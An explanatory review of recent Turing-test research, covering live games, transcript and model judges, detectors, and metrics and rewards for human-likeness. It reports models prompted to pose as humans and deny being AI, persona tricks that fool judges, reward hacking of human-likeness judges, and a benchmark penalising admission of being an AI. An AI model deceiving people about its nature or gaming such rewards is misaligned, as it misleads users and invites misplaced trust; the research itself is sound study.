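Five minutes leaves little time to hold two conversations, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study in which every game lasted 15 minutes. They recruited 205 new Prolific participants, who played 396 games and exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona.

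GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). The counts give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 51% to 67% for GPT-5, 48% to 63% for LLaMa and 11% to 26% for ELIZA. Interrogators picked out ELIZA more often than chance (p < 0.001) but did no better than chance against the other two. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was borderline significant (p = 0.023, or 0.05 after correction for testing two models). LLaMa's lead was not significant (p = 0.17).

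Jones and Bergen conclude that the earlier results were not an artefact of time pressure. That is fair with respect to passing, but the machines won less often in the longer games. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa with its persona won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the longer ones. ELIZA's win rate fell from 27% to 17%. The win rate for the newest OpenAI model in each study fell from 76% to 59%, but the model changed as well as the time limit, and the persona had been chosen in the pilot for GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5.

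The comparison is cleanest for LLaMa, and its nine-point drop could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). Jones and Bergen also found that interrogators in the longer study who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, but in the original five-minute games, interrogators were more accurate against LLaMa when the conversation lasted longer. Extra time may help a little, but tripling it did not enable ordinary people to pick out either model. An hour might, and so might several conversations over a week, which would be closer to how a romance fraudster works.

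### Judges with little at stake

The experiment shows that lay people who know they may be talking to a machine, and who have a real person to compare it with, can still pick the wrong one most of the time. It is weaker evidence about experts or people with a strong reason to be careful. The undergraduates received course credit and the Prolific workers a flat $13.75 for about 50 minutes, apparently with no bonus for a correct verdict. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying for accuracy, and letting people practise with feedback.

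The human witnesses, like the interrogators, had little to gain from winning, and a witness who gives short, bored answers makes it easier for the machine to pass as human. If the experimenters paid both people for a correct verdict, interrogators might question harder and witnesses might try harder to prove that they were human.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used incentives of this kind in a related game. The interrogator chats with two people, a friend and an impersonator who also knows that friend, and has to say which is the real friend. In games with only human players, the interrogator and the friend each received $5 for a correct answer, and the impersonator received $10 for a wrong one. Interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not distinguishable from chance. People can therefore find it hard to identify someone they know from text even with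 money at stake, at least when the game confines them to a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper.

The researchers then replaced the human impersonator with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. They gave it the lead author's autobiography, a personality profile and access to an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations. His friends and colleagues picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds (65%). The 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 43% to 82%, so they may have been guessing or may have been quite good at telling the two apart. The prompt told the model to imitate the author but did not mention deception or an interrogator.

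Imitating a specific person is harder than passing for an unspecified human. It is also more alarming if it works, since a fraudster would often rather pose as someone's brother than as a stranger. But 20 rounds are too few to show that it works. The paid games had no machine in them, so they don't show whether money makes people better at spotting one.

Di Maio and colleagues ran a somewhat better test of expertise, though against weaker models. They put people and models together in group chats of four for three minutes, then had everyone name the humans. Of the 17 human participants, 13 came from computing. The human judges scored 72% for accuracy, but it is unclear what that figure measures. Di Maio and colleagues describe an answer as correct only if it names all the humans and nobody else, which random guessing would achieve one time in eight. Elsewhere they present the score as the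 accuracy of labelling individual participants, for which random guessing would score much higher.

The machines in these chats were easy to spot. They were fairly small, openly available models that sent far more messages than the people did, wrote messages more than three times as long, and spelled better. The result suggests that people with a technical background can spot an AI whose habits are barely disguised, which is a different task from spotting GPT-4.5.

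### A newer model in Finnish

The models in the San Diego experiment are now old. The newest model in these live tests is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Segersven and Henttonen tested it in Finland in May 2026 (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026).

Segersven and Henttonen expected Finns to identify the model, because it had presumably learned from much less Finnish than English text and because everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the formal written language. In their game, a judge typed a question and saw two answers side by side, one from another participant and one from the model. The judge guessed which was human, then asked another question, and gave a final verdict after at least three rounds. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

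Of the 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model met the criterion that Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance, that accuracy should not differ significantly from chance. With so few games, that criterion is easy to meet. Among the 33 judges who decided, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 35% to 67%. The study also had no weak chatbot like ELIZA to test whether the judges could recognise a poor imitation. The result still makes it unlikely that Finnish speakers can easily spot the model, which is what the researchers had predicted.

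The judges often mistook colloquial Finnish for a sign of a human author. Of the 23 round-by-round assessments that cited it, only two were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. One judge chose an answer because it lacked a comma and used a spoken verb form, but the model had written it. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life or for the known limitations of language models. These results are much clearer evidence than the San Diego study's that relying on an outdated clue can make people wrong more often than chance.

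The Finnish study also complicates the findings about personas. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt, instead of writing a persona themselves. It proposed a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, hesitates, forgets details, avoids lists and constant friendly approval, and claims to be human if asked. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have been able to describe well what makes a witness look human, an ability that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did not demonstrate when they received only a goal.

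That could be progress, or it could be a result of asking the model to design a character before playing one. The San Diego researchers did not ask GPT-4.5 to do this, and it might have come up with something similar. The Finnish researchers did not test GPT-5.2 without its self-written prompt either, so the size of the persona effect for newer models is unknown. Their software also gave the model the length of the human's answer and instructed it to write about the same amount, an advantage it would lack in an ordinary chat.

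Segersven and Henttonen regard the test as a measure of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and they expect the answer to vary. They mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The climbers were experts in climbing rather than in AI. None of these studies combines judges who know language models well, rewards for accuracy and a leading model.

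### Machines that speak

People may find it easier to identify a machine that talks than one that types, because a talking machine also has to sound human. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They recorded 28 volunteers talking with the systems, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds, and asked 397 people to judge whether the second speaker was human. The listeners made 2,968 judgements, and earned points and a place on a leaderboard for correct answers.

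No system came close to passing. Listeners judged the systems human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The researchers had tried to help the systems by giving them human roles, telling them to hide their identity, and discarding recordings in which they revealed it.

The systems' delivery was a bigger problem than their words. When raters scored the recordings on 18 aspects of human-likeness, the systems came close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what had been said. They did badly on rhythm, stress and emotional expression, and they rarely hesitated or breathed audibly. Li and colleagues also had synthetic voices read scripted dialogues between two speakers. These passed as human less often than real conversations but more often than most of the nine systems, which suggests an artificial voice is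 only part of what gives a system away.

Listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Jones and Bergen found no such advantage in text. Experience may help more with voices, where the flaws are audible, than with text from a model with a good persona. But the listeners in this study could only play a recording, so they couldn't interrupt the speaker or ask questions.

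## Transcripts and paired texts: does the text or the judge fail?

An interrogator may mistake the machine for the human because its messages don't detectably differ from a person's, or because the interrogator overlooks or misreads a difference. Training or software could help only in the second case. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate suggests misreading, but it doesn't show how much information the messages contained. To find that out, researchers give the same text to different judges.

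### Reading someone else's conversation

In a displaced test, the judge reads the transcript of a conversation someone else conducted. Rathi and colleagues gave the transcripts of their 616 live two-party games to 50 people from the same student population as the interrogators. Each read 50 transcripts, for a total of 2,500 verdicts, or about four per conversation. The readers could not choose the questions or see how long a witness took to reply.

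Even without asking their own questions, the readers were right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the live interrogators. The difference is not significant, but a rough 95% interval for it runs from about zero to eight points, so asking questions may still help a little. Rathi and colleagues suggest that interrogators may not know which questions would expose a machine, or that models may be good enough to pass as human even when questioned.

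An earlier version of the experiment, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger gap of 16 points, but its readers and interrogators came from different populations. The readers agreed with the interrogator's verdict only 55% of the time, compared with 68% when both groups came from the same population. People with similar backgrounds probably look for similar things in a conversation, so the earlier gap may have come more from who the readers were than from their absence from the conversation.

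The most successful machine was GPT-4o with a persona prompt that told it to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. Readers called it human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for real people. When the prompt told GPT-4o only that it was in a Turing test and had to persuade the interrogator, readers called it human 30% of the time. The readers were paying attention, since they recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time. One judge was 100% confident that the persona was a person because it used "hbu" and "prob". Another was just as confident that a real person was an AI, partly because of the snacks that person planned to take to a party.

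### A model as the judge

In 1996, Stuart Watt proposed the inverted test, in which a machine serves as the judge. He wanted to know whether a machine attributes minds to others the way people do, so the machine passes if it can tell apart the same witnesses that people can, and no others. A judge that was much better than people would not pass. Researchers have since used the test mainly to measure accuracy.

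Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same transcripts and instructions as their readers. It was right 49% of the time, significantly less often than either human group, and they conclude that it is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines. But GPT-4o called 81% of the witnesses human, and correcting for that lean gives a different picture:

| Judge | Humans called human | Machines called human | Accuracy | d' | c |
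|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 71% | 40% | 64% | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Readers | 73% | 47% | 60% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 75% | 49% | 0.73 | −1.04 |

On these figures, GPT-4o separated people from machines about as well as the readers did, but it had a much lower threshold for calling a witness human. This hurt its accuracy because 64% of the transcripts had a machine witness. The d' values come from pooled rates and are approximate, but they don't support the conclusion that GPT-4o was less sensitive than people.

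GPT-4o still judged the best persona to be human 95% of the time, even though GPT-4o had also generated that persona's text.

In these comparisons, different judges often fail on the same transcripts. The transcripts may have lacked the information needed to identify the writer, or every judge may have missed the same clues. Deciding between these explanations requires a measure of the text that does not depend on a judge's verdict.

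### Measuring the text separately from the judge

Zhao and colleagues provide such a measure by dividing the problem into what they call encoding, readout and meta-readout. Encoding is the information the text contains about its author. Readout is a judge's use of that information, and meta-readout is the judge's ability to report which features they used.

Zhao and colleagues used answers to questions about eight short stories involving bluffing, irony, misunderstandings and the like. Each question asked what a character was thinking or doing. They paired a person's answer with a model's answer to the same question, using only correct answers so that mistakes in reasoning would not reveal the author. They made 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5. Each of 3,824 people judged one pair and explained their choice. Half had to find the human's answer and half the AI's.

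To measure encoding, the researchers described each answer by 12 features, including its length, typos, punctuation, repetition, level of detail and emotional content. For each pair, they subtracted one answer's features from the other's and trained a logistic regression on the differences. This classifier multiplies each difference by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the human's answer came first. A positive weight on typos, for example, means that more typos make an answer more likely to be the human's.

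The classifier classified 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 correctly, and 92.5% of those with GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were therefore closer to people's, but they still contained nearly all the information needed to identify the author. A low score would have been harder to interpret, since the classifier's 12 features might have been the wrong ones.

People made much less of the same pairs. The table shows d' for each kind of judge, calculated without the factor of root 2:

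| Judge | Machine answers by | Looking for the AI | Looking for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

With GPT-5's answers, people were right roughly 65% of the time when looking for the AI and 55% when looking for the human. As a judge, GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time. Its d' was close to the maximum possible, since Zhao and colleagues calculated d' for each pair from only eight verdicts and used a small-sample correction that caps it at about 2.6.

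The difference between the two tasks is evidence that people were failing to use the text. Each pair contained one human and one AI answer, so identifying either one also identified the other. Yet changing the question cut people's d' from 0.77 to 0.27 on the same texts.

The comparison with the classifier is a little unfair to people, however, because the classifier was trained on labelled pairs, while each person judged one pair without practice. Its accuracy shows that the texts contained the information, but not that an untrained reader should have found it. GPT-5 is a better comparison because it also received no labelled examples, though it was judging its own answers and may have detected features of its own writing.

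### How people went wrong

Zhao and colleagues then trained the same kind of classifier to predict each group's verdicts instead of the true authors. Its weights show which features drew judges towards one answer or the other. Calling the true weights e and the judges' weights r, they compared the two sets in two ways:

overlap = Σ |eᵢ| × |rᵢ| / (‖e‖ × ‖r‖)

alignment = Σ eᵢ × rᵢ / (‖e‖ × ‖r‖)

The sums run over the 12 features, and ‖e‖ and ‖r‖ are the overall sizes of the two sets of weights. Overlap runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much judges relied on the informative features, even if they mistook signs of a human for signs of a machine or vice versa. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and also takes into account whether they interpreted those features correctly.

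Suppose only length and typos matter, with true weights of −0.8 and +0.6, so that long answers point to an AI and typos to a person. A judge with weights of +0.8 and +0.6 relies on each feature exactly as much as it should, but wrongly takes long answers as a sign of a person. The overlap is 1, the maximum, but the alignment is −0.28.

GPT-4 made this mistake as a judge. It tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the person. Its alignment was 0.57 in one task and −0.76 in the other.

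People correctly used length to tell GPT-4's answers from human ones, since GPT-4's were longer. Their alignment was 0.78 when looking for the AI and 0.70 when looking for the human. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's but had denser punctuation and fewer typos. People made little use of those features and kept relying on length. Their alignment fell to 0.62 and 0.35, while GPT-5's was 0.92 in both tasks.

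A German study also suggests that people rely on a text's length when judging who wrote it. According to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), Sophie Körner and her colleagues asked 70 people and seven chatbots to describe themselves in writing. Ten human judges identified the authors correctly about 83% of the time, but did worse when the researchers matched the texts for length.

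People may be able to replace an outdated clue with a new one. In Zhao and colleagues' study, participants who used chatbots at least a few times a week were more accurate than other participants at identifying GPT-5's answer, and relied more on punctuation and typos when doing so. But they were no better at identifying the human's answer, and frequent users may differ from others in ways besides experience.

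### Can judges say what they used?

For meta-readout, the researchers used GPT-4o to code each explanation for the features the judge mentioned and whether the judge treated them as signs of a person or an AI. They then used the same two indices to compare these reasons with the weights behind the verdicts.

GPT-5's explanations were a poor guide to its verdicts, with an alignment of only 0.30. They named many of the features it used but got the direction of some wrong. For example, they listed detailed, readable and analytical writing as signs of an AI, although these qualities counted towards a human verdict.

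People's explanations matched their verdicts better, with an alignment of about 0.63 in the GPT-4 experiments, and they also matched better than GPT-5's in the later ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people are worse than GPT-5 at using the clues but better at reporting which ones they used. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. When people were looking for GPT-5's answer, the features they mentioned overlapped with the ones they used no more than chance would predict. And because each person judged only one pair, the index compares the group's average reasons with its average behaviour, so it doesn't show that any individual knew why they had chosen an answer.

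### Nobody told GPT-5 to pass for human

Zhao and colleagues did not instruct the models to imitate people when responding to the stories. They attribute the growing similarity between the models' answers and people's to general improvements in the models. A judge who mistook GPT-5's answer for a person's formed a false belief, but the task did not require or reward causing that belief. The experiment measures how recognisable a model's ordinary writing is, and provides little evidence of how well the model could disguise it.

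A disguise might remove the clues that the classifier used. In the San Diego experiment, the persona required the models never to end a sentence with a full stop, to leave out apostrophes and to keep most replies under five words. These instructions directly change length and punctuation, so we can't assume that the 92.5% figure applies to a Turing test.

### Seven chatbots that missed almost every machine

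A study from Université Paris Cité, *When machines judge humanness*, seems to contradict GPT-5's success as a judge. Its interrogators were seven models from 2025: ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2.1, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each could ask a hidden participant up to ten questions. The participant was either one of 20 volunteers or one of the same seven models. According to the Russian business site Инк, the interrogators had been told that participants might lie.

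The machines played under two prompts. One briefly told them to behave like a human, and the other gave them the character of a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and sometimes makes typos. Claude at first refused to pose as a human, and agreed only after the researchers explained that this was part of a study. The refusal is evidence about propensity, but it was easy to overcome, since anyone who wanted Claude to do this could have offered the same explanation.

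The interrogators caught a machine in only three of 98 tests. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that all three were among the 49 tests with the short prompt rather than the detailed character. Answers that were too neat and structured gave those machines away. The detailed character removed that clue and brought the average answer down to 39 words, close to the volunteers' 38.

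Interrogators correctly identified the volunteers as human in 123 of 140 tests (88%), but they also called the machines human in 97% of tests. These rates give a c of about −1.5, an even stronger lean toward "human" than GPT-4o's, and a d' of about −0.7. The interrogators were right in 126 of all 238 tests (53%), whereas answering "human" every time would have made them right in 140 (59%). On average, they put the probability of being human at 0.88 for the machines and 0.78 for the volunteers.

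The interrogators asked most often about emotions, memory and behaviour, and usually based their verdicts on whether the personality and feelings seemed genuine. Questions about human experience had worked poorly for the San Diego interrogators too.

### Why the results clash

The two studies differ in test format, the instructions given to the machines, and the models used as judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the San Diego conversations, helps to separate these influences. The researchers showed a range of models 557 pairs of transcripts and asked which witness in each pair was human.

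The Paris interrogators judged one witness at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, was right 77% of the time when it classified single dialogues in this benchmark and 89% when it chose between two. Signal detection theory predicts that the change of format alone would raise accuracy from 77% to about 86%. But a forced choice would probably not have helped the Paris interrogators, because they rated the machines more likely than the volunteers to be human and so would often have picked the machine as the human.

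The persona reduced accuracy more for models that judge by reading than for the human interrogators in the same games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the machine had no persona and 59% when it had one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%, and the humans fell from 69% to 40%. Zhao and colleagues' GPT-5 was never tested against a persona of this kind. But a detailed persona can't fully explain the Paris results, because 46 of the 49 machines with only a short prompt also escaped detection.

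The remaining difference is the judge. On the San Diego pairs, GPT-4 was right 48% of the time, GPT-5.1 up to 68% and GPT-5.5 up to 76%. Claude Opus 4.1, which is newer than the Claude model in the Paris study, was right only about 60% of the time. The Paris interrogators would therefore probably have been poor judges even without the personas, which made their task harder. Körner's study also suggests this. Its six chatbot judges, also older models, were right only 67% of the time and often failed to recognise their own writing.

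Newer judges may also have an advantage that has little to do with skill. Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges were released after the machines they judged, and may have seen those machines' writing during training. This can't fully explain GPT-5's success in Zhao and colleagues' study, because GPT-5 was both the judge and the writer. None of these experiments tests a current judge against an equally current machine with a good persona.

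### Evidence that people can't see

GPTZero's results come closest to showing whether a persona removes the information that identifies a machine or only hides it from people. The program estimates how likely a language model would be to choose each word, and treats a run of likely choices as a sign of machine writing. It remained accurate when the machines had a persona. It did badly only against ELIZA, whose stock phrases do not come from a language model, and was right in 59% of those pairs. That implies an accuracy of about 93% against the language models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, by contrast, recognised ELIZA every time.

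So the conversations in which people took GPT-4.5 for the human did contain enough information to identify it, and the interrogators' failure was, in Zhao and colleagues' terms, one of readout. But it would be harsh to call this carelessness, because no one can calculate word probabilities in their head while chatting. People can learn to notice punctuation, but they may be unable to see the patterns GPTZero relies on without software. These patterns are hard for software to find too. On the San Diego pairs, a classifier that only counted words scored 47%, and DetectGPT, an open-source detector, scored 46%.

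Automatic detectors also beat readers on other kinds of text. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, tested two detectors that reached 88%, clearly above their human participants. Detectors do less well when researchers adapt a model to write like particular people. According to the Russian press report *ИИ всё ещё не умеет убедительно имитировать человеческое общение* (2026), one team adapted nine openly available models to imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and classifiers distinguished the models' replies from the users' own only 70% to 80% of the time. The models matched the users' sentence lengths and word counts better than their emotional tone, which remained the most reliable sign of a machine.

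## Human-likeness as something to measure and train for

A detector and a human reader can disagree about a text because they compare it with different things. A human-likeness score may measure how closely a text resembles what people write, how closely it resembles what judges expect people to write, or how readily a model claims to have human attributes such as a body, a childhood or a job. A Turing test score depends most directly on judges' expectations.

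A chatbot asked about its first job might reply, "my uncle's bakery when i was 16, up at 4 every day lol". It would be claiming a human life and typing in a way that fits a common idea of how people type, but its reply may still not resemble what people write. If most people gave longer and messier answers to that question, a classifier trained on those answers would easily pick out the chatbot's. If the chatbot instead replied "never had one lol, i'm a chatbot", its style would be just as human, but it would no longer be claiming a human life. A judge might well mistake a real person who wrote "I was employed as a bakery assistant from 2009 to 2011" for a machine.

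Zhao and colleagues measured actual resemblance by training a classifier on features of paired answers. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) also compares the language itself rather than people's judgements of it. Most other measures concern judges' expectations or a model's claims about itself.

### Profiles that seemed more human than real ones

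Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, were the first to show clearly that judges rely on the wrong cues and that a machine can exploit this. They collected self-descriptions by Airbnb hosts, freelancers and dating-site users, and trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, to write similar ones. In three main experiments, 4,000 people each read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them machine-written, and rated how likely each was to have been written by a human.

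Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. The researchers offered some of them a $3 bonus for getting at least nine of 12 profiles right, and told others after each rating whether they had been correct, but neither improved accuracy. Participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict, so they weren't answering entirely at random. They seem to have shared some ideas about how machines write, but those ideas led to wrong answers about as often as right ones.

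To find out what these ideas were, the researchers measured about 180 features of the texts and asked another 1,300 people to label nonsense, repetition and grammatical problems. They then compared the features that made participants suspect a machine with the features that actually pointed to one:

| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that people judged it AI-written | Change in the odds that it was AI-written |
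|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |

People were right to suspect nonsense and repetition, but wrong about the other three. They also took first-person language and mentions of family as signs of a human, although neither distinguished the two kinds of profile. A rule that used only the labels for nonsense and repetition was right 58.8% of the time, so the texts contained a little evidence that an ordinary reader could have used.

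The researchers then tested whether a machine could exploit the mistakes. They generated many new profiles and used statistical models of the participants' judgements to select the 20% most likely to pass as human. The models correctly predicted individual judgements only about 58% of the time. Even so, in three further experiments with 600 new participants, people called the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for unselected machine profiles and 51.7% for real ones. By the yes/no formula, d' was about zero for the unselected profiles and about −0.36 for the selected ones.

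The same language models wrote the profiles in both cases. Filtering their output raised the score by 14 points without making them any better at writing, reasoning or planning a deception. Jakesch and colleagues point out that writing about family requires no advance in intelligence, and they conclude that people's failure to spot AI text is a sign of human vulnerability rather than machine intelligence.

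Later work shows that the misleading cues change over time. These participants were somewhat more likely to suspect a machine when they saw bad grammar, perhaps because they expected AI to be clumsy. A few years later, the most convincing machine in Rathi and colleagues' transcripts had been prompted to make spelling and grammar mistakes. People had come to expect AI to be polished, and a prompt could exploit that expectation without a statistical model of their judgements.

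*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that warmer replies made a model seem more human, with most of the gain coming between minimal and medium warmth. The model's competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed.

### A score for human-like tone

Verdicts are expensive to collect, and they depend on who gives them. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, propose a score that a program can calculate for any text. It uses GPT-2 to estimate whether the text is more likely to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said":

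HumT = log [P("He said" or "She said", then the text) / P("It said", then the text)]

A positive score means the text sounds more like something a person would say. For example, "Hello!" gets a positive score, while a piece of computer code gets a negative one. The program uses only the first 300 characters of each text. The scores broadly agreed with the judgements of four student annotators.

Model replies scored lower on HumT than people's answers to the same prompts, but higher than ordinary web pages. HumT measures how much a text sounds like a particular person talking, which is nearer to what judges expect of a human witness. It can't measure how closely a text resembles human writing in general, because people wrote most of the web pages, which scored lowest.

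Cheng and colleagues applied the score to five datasets that record which of two or more replies people preferred. The preferred replies had a less human-like tone in all five. The largest gap was about 4%, in a dataset with many questions about values and controversial issues. For greetings, the preferred replies were about 3% more human-like, but that difference was not significant.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that users prefer less human-like replies, but their follow-up gives weaker support. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 pairs of replies to favour a less human-like tone, then asked people to compare it with the original. Participants preferred the new model's reply for 40% of prompts and the original's for 36%, which is not a significant difference. Tone also tends to vary with other qualities. A reply that opens with "happy to help" takes longer to reach the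 point, and some participants liked the new model because it was concise. Others objected to the pretence itself, including one who disliked the AI "implying that it's sorry". The results suggest that a general-purpose assistant loses little by sounding less human. They are weaker evidence about companions or emotional support, which the datasets mostly don't cover.

Cheng and colleagues also link human-like tone to potential harms. HumT rose with scores for social closeness (a correlation of 0.87), femininity (0.47) and warmth (0.45), and fell with social status (−0.80). They argue that closeness and warmth can encourage misplaced trust, and that femininity combined with low status reinforces stereotypes. But they calculated these scores in the same way as HumT, using different opening phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said", so some of the correlation may come from the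 shared method. They also did not measure whether anyone trusted a model too much.

*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), a successor to this work, combines HumT with counts of first-person pronouns and records whether a model gives a moral verdict when asked. A model can imply that it has human opinions by passing judgement, even if its tone is impersonal.

### Claims that build up over a conversation

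HumT would give nearly the same score to a friendly reply and one that invents a childhood. AnthroBench, the benchmark from Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues' *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), counts such behaviours separately. It covers 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states such as emotions, and attempts to build a relationship with the user.

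A language model plays the user and opens with one of 960 prompts, such as a remark about feeling burnt out followed by a question about what the other party enjoyed as a child. The conversation lasts five turns, and three other models then label each reply. A behaviour counts as present if at least two of them find it. (A program simply counts first-person pronouns.)

The four models tested, all from 2024, behaved similarly. They used first-person pronouns and validated the user's feelings in more than half of their messages, and they acted in human-like ways most often in conversations about friendship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers' training may suppress claims about family or childhood while encouraging friendly behaviour. If so, a model can score low on such claims and still seem very human.

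For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening turn, so tests that cover only a model's first answer will miss much of this behaviour. Once a model had behaved in one of these ways, it was more likely to do so in its next reply.

The researchers then checked whether the counts matched people's impressions. They asked 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first prompted to show many of the behaviours and the second to show few. On average, people rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. They were also more likely to describe the first version as they would a person.

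The experiment changed all the behaviours together, so it doesn't show which ones mattered. The participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, so their ratings do show how humanlike a chatbot can seem to people who aren't mistaken about what it is. A high rating on such a survey is not evidence that the model deceived anyone about what it was.

*Not What, But How* (2026) offers a similar checklist for auditing individual replies. Its nine cues include empathy, validation, and references to the model's own relationships, life events and childhood memories. Keeping the cues separate lets a developer allow empathy but forbid invented memories, which a single score for human-likeness would not.

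### What a judge's verdict rewards

Developers can also use these measures as training targets. In reinforcement learning, a program assigns a reward to each of the model's outputs and adjusts the model to get higher rewards. If the reward depends on whether a judge thinks a person wrote the text, the model learns to produce whatever that judge takes for human writing, whether or not people write that way.

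Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, a report from the company NatureSelect, describe how training for human-likeness can go wrong. They were training a companion chatbot and first used existing language models as judges, which gave higher and higher rewards to increasingly strange text. They then trained their own judge and found that it needed the conversation as well as the reply. When given only isolated sentences, it rewarded text that had a human style but made no sense in context.

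Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, tried to guard against the problem. They trained a small model to write as a particular person would, based on that person's earlier messages. A larger model compared its reply with the person's real one and gave a score s from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the two seemed equally likely to be the real one and higher scores favoured the model. The reward was:

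reward = [min(s, 5) − 1] / 6

The formula treats every score above 5 as a 5, because a reply that seems much more human than a real person's probably exploits the judge's biases. Wang and colleagues had seen this happen in early experiments. But the cap still leaves some incentive to seem more human than a real person, since an even match earns 0.5 and a score of 5 or more earns about 0.67.

In a test, 360 human participants judged the trained model's replies to chatbots more human than the real person's 57% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 62%. On Reddit discussions, they did so 50% of the time. For a version that the researchers had trained to match the content of people's real replies, the figures were 50% on chats and 52% on Reddit.

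Seeming human is also easier than predicting what a particular person would say. When the researchers gave the model only a summary of someone's traits, without their earlier messages, it seemed about as human as it did with the messages, but its replies were less similar to the person's real ones.

Some training targets also discourage honesty about identity. In *AnthroDial* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models play characters who exchange messages, and an automatic judge scores them against a long list of criteria. A model that mentions being an AI gets zero for the whole conversation, the same penalty as for giving dangerous advice. In the video game part of the benchmark, one criterion about avoiding punctuation between phrases carries about 45% of the weight for individual messages. After training on the benchmark's criteria, a model with 9 billion parameters scored at least 0.98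 out of 1 in all three settings, ahead of every larger model tested by margins ranging from slight to substantial. These scores measure how well the model learned the criteria, including the rule against admitting that it is an AI.

The judge can even be the model itself. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) used the original model to grade its own human-like behaviour, with a reward meant to strengthen emotional expression and stop the model from becoming distant.

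Rewarding an AI system for being mistaken for a person rewards it for causing a false belief, at least when the judge is a person. Training on such a reward is therefore one of the routes to deceptive behaviour that Jones and Bergen list.

### Should developers aim for it?

One reason to make AI human-like is usability. Some participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the original model because it was friendly and engaging. Companionship is a stronger reason. Zhang and colleagues argue that people increasingly want an AI that is emotionally aware and adapts to them, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which AI companions reduced momentary loneliness.

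Researchers also need convincing simulations of people to test assistants or try out social science experiments before recruiting participants. AnthroBench relies on a simulated user to test chatbots. Raters gave the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots.

The main objection to training AI systems to be human-like is that people may misplace their trust in them. Ibrahim et al. and Cheng et al. cite research suggesting that people may overestimate a human-like system's accuracy, tell it private information or become emotionally dependent on it. Wang et al. add that a model trained to imitate a particular person is inherently well suited to impersonation and fraud.

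These arguments conflict less than they seem. A simulated research subject need not deceive anyone, because the researcher knows what it is. Companionship is a harder case, because some of the benefit may depend on the user falsely believing that the companion is human. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kleinert and others, which found that AI was better than people at establishing closeness in emotional conversations, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. If that holds for companion apps, developers can't assume that an app that discloses it is an AI will offer the same closeness.

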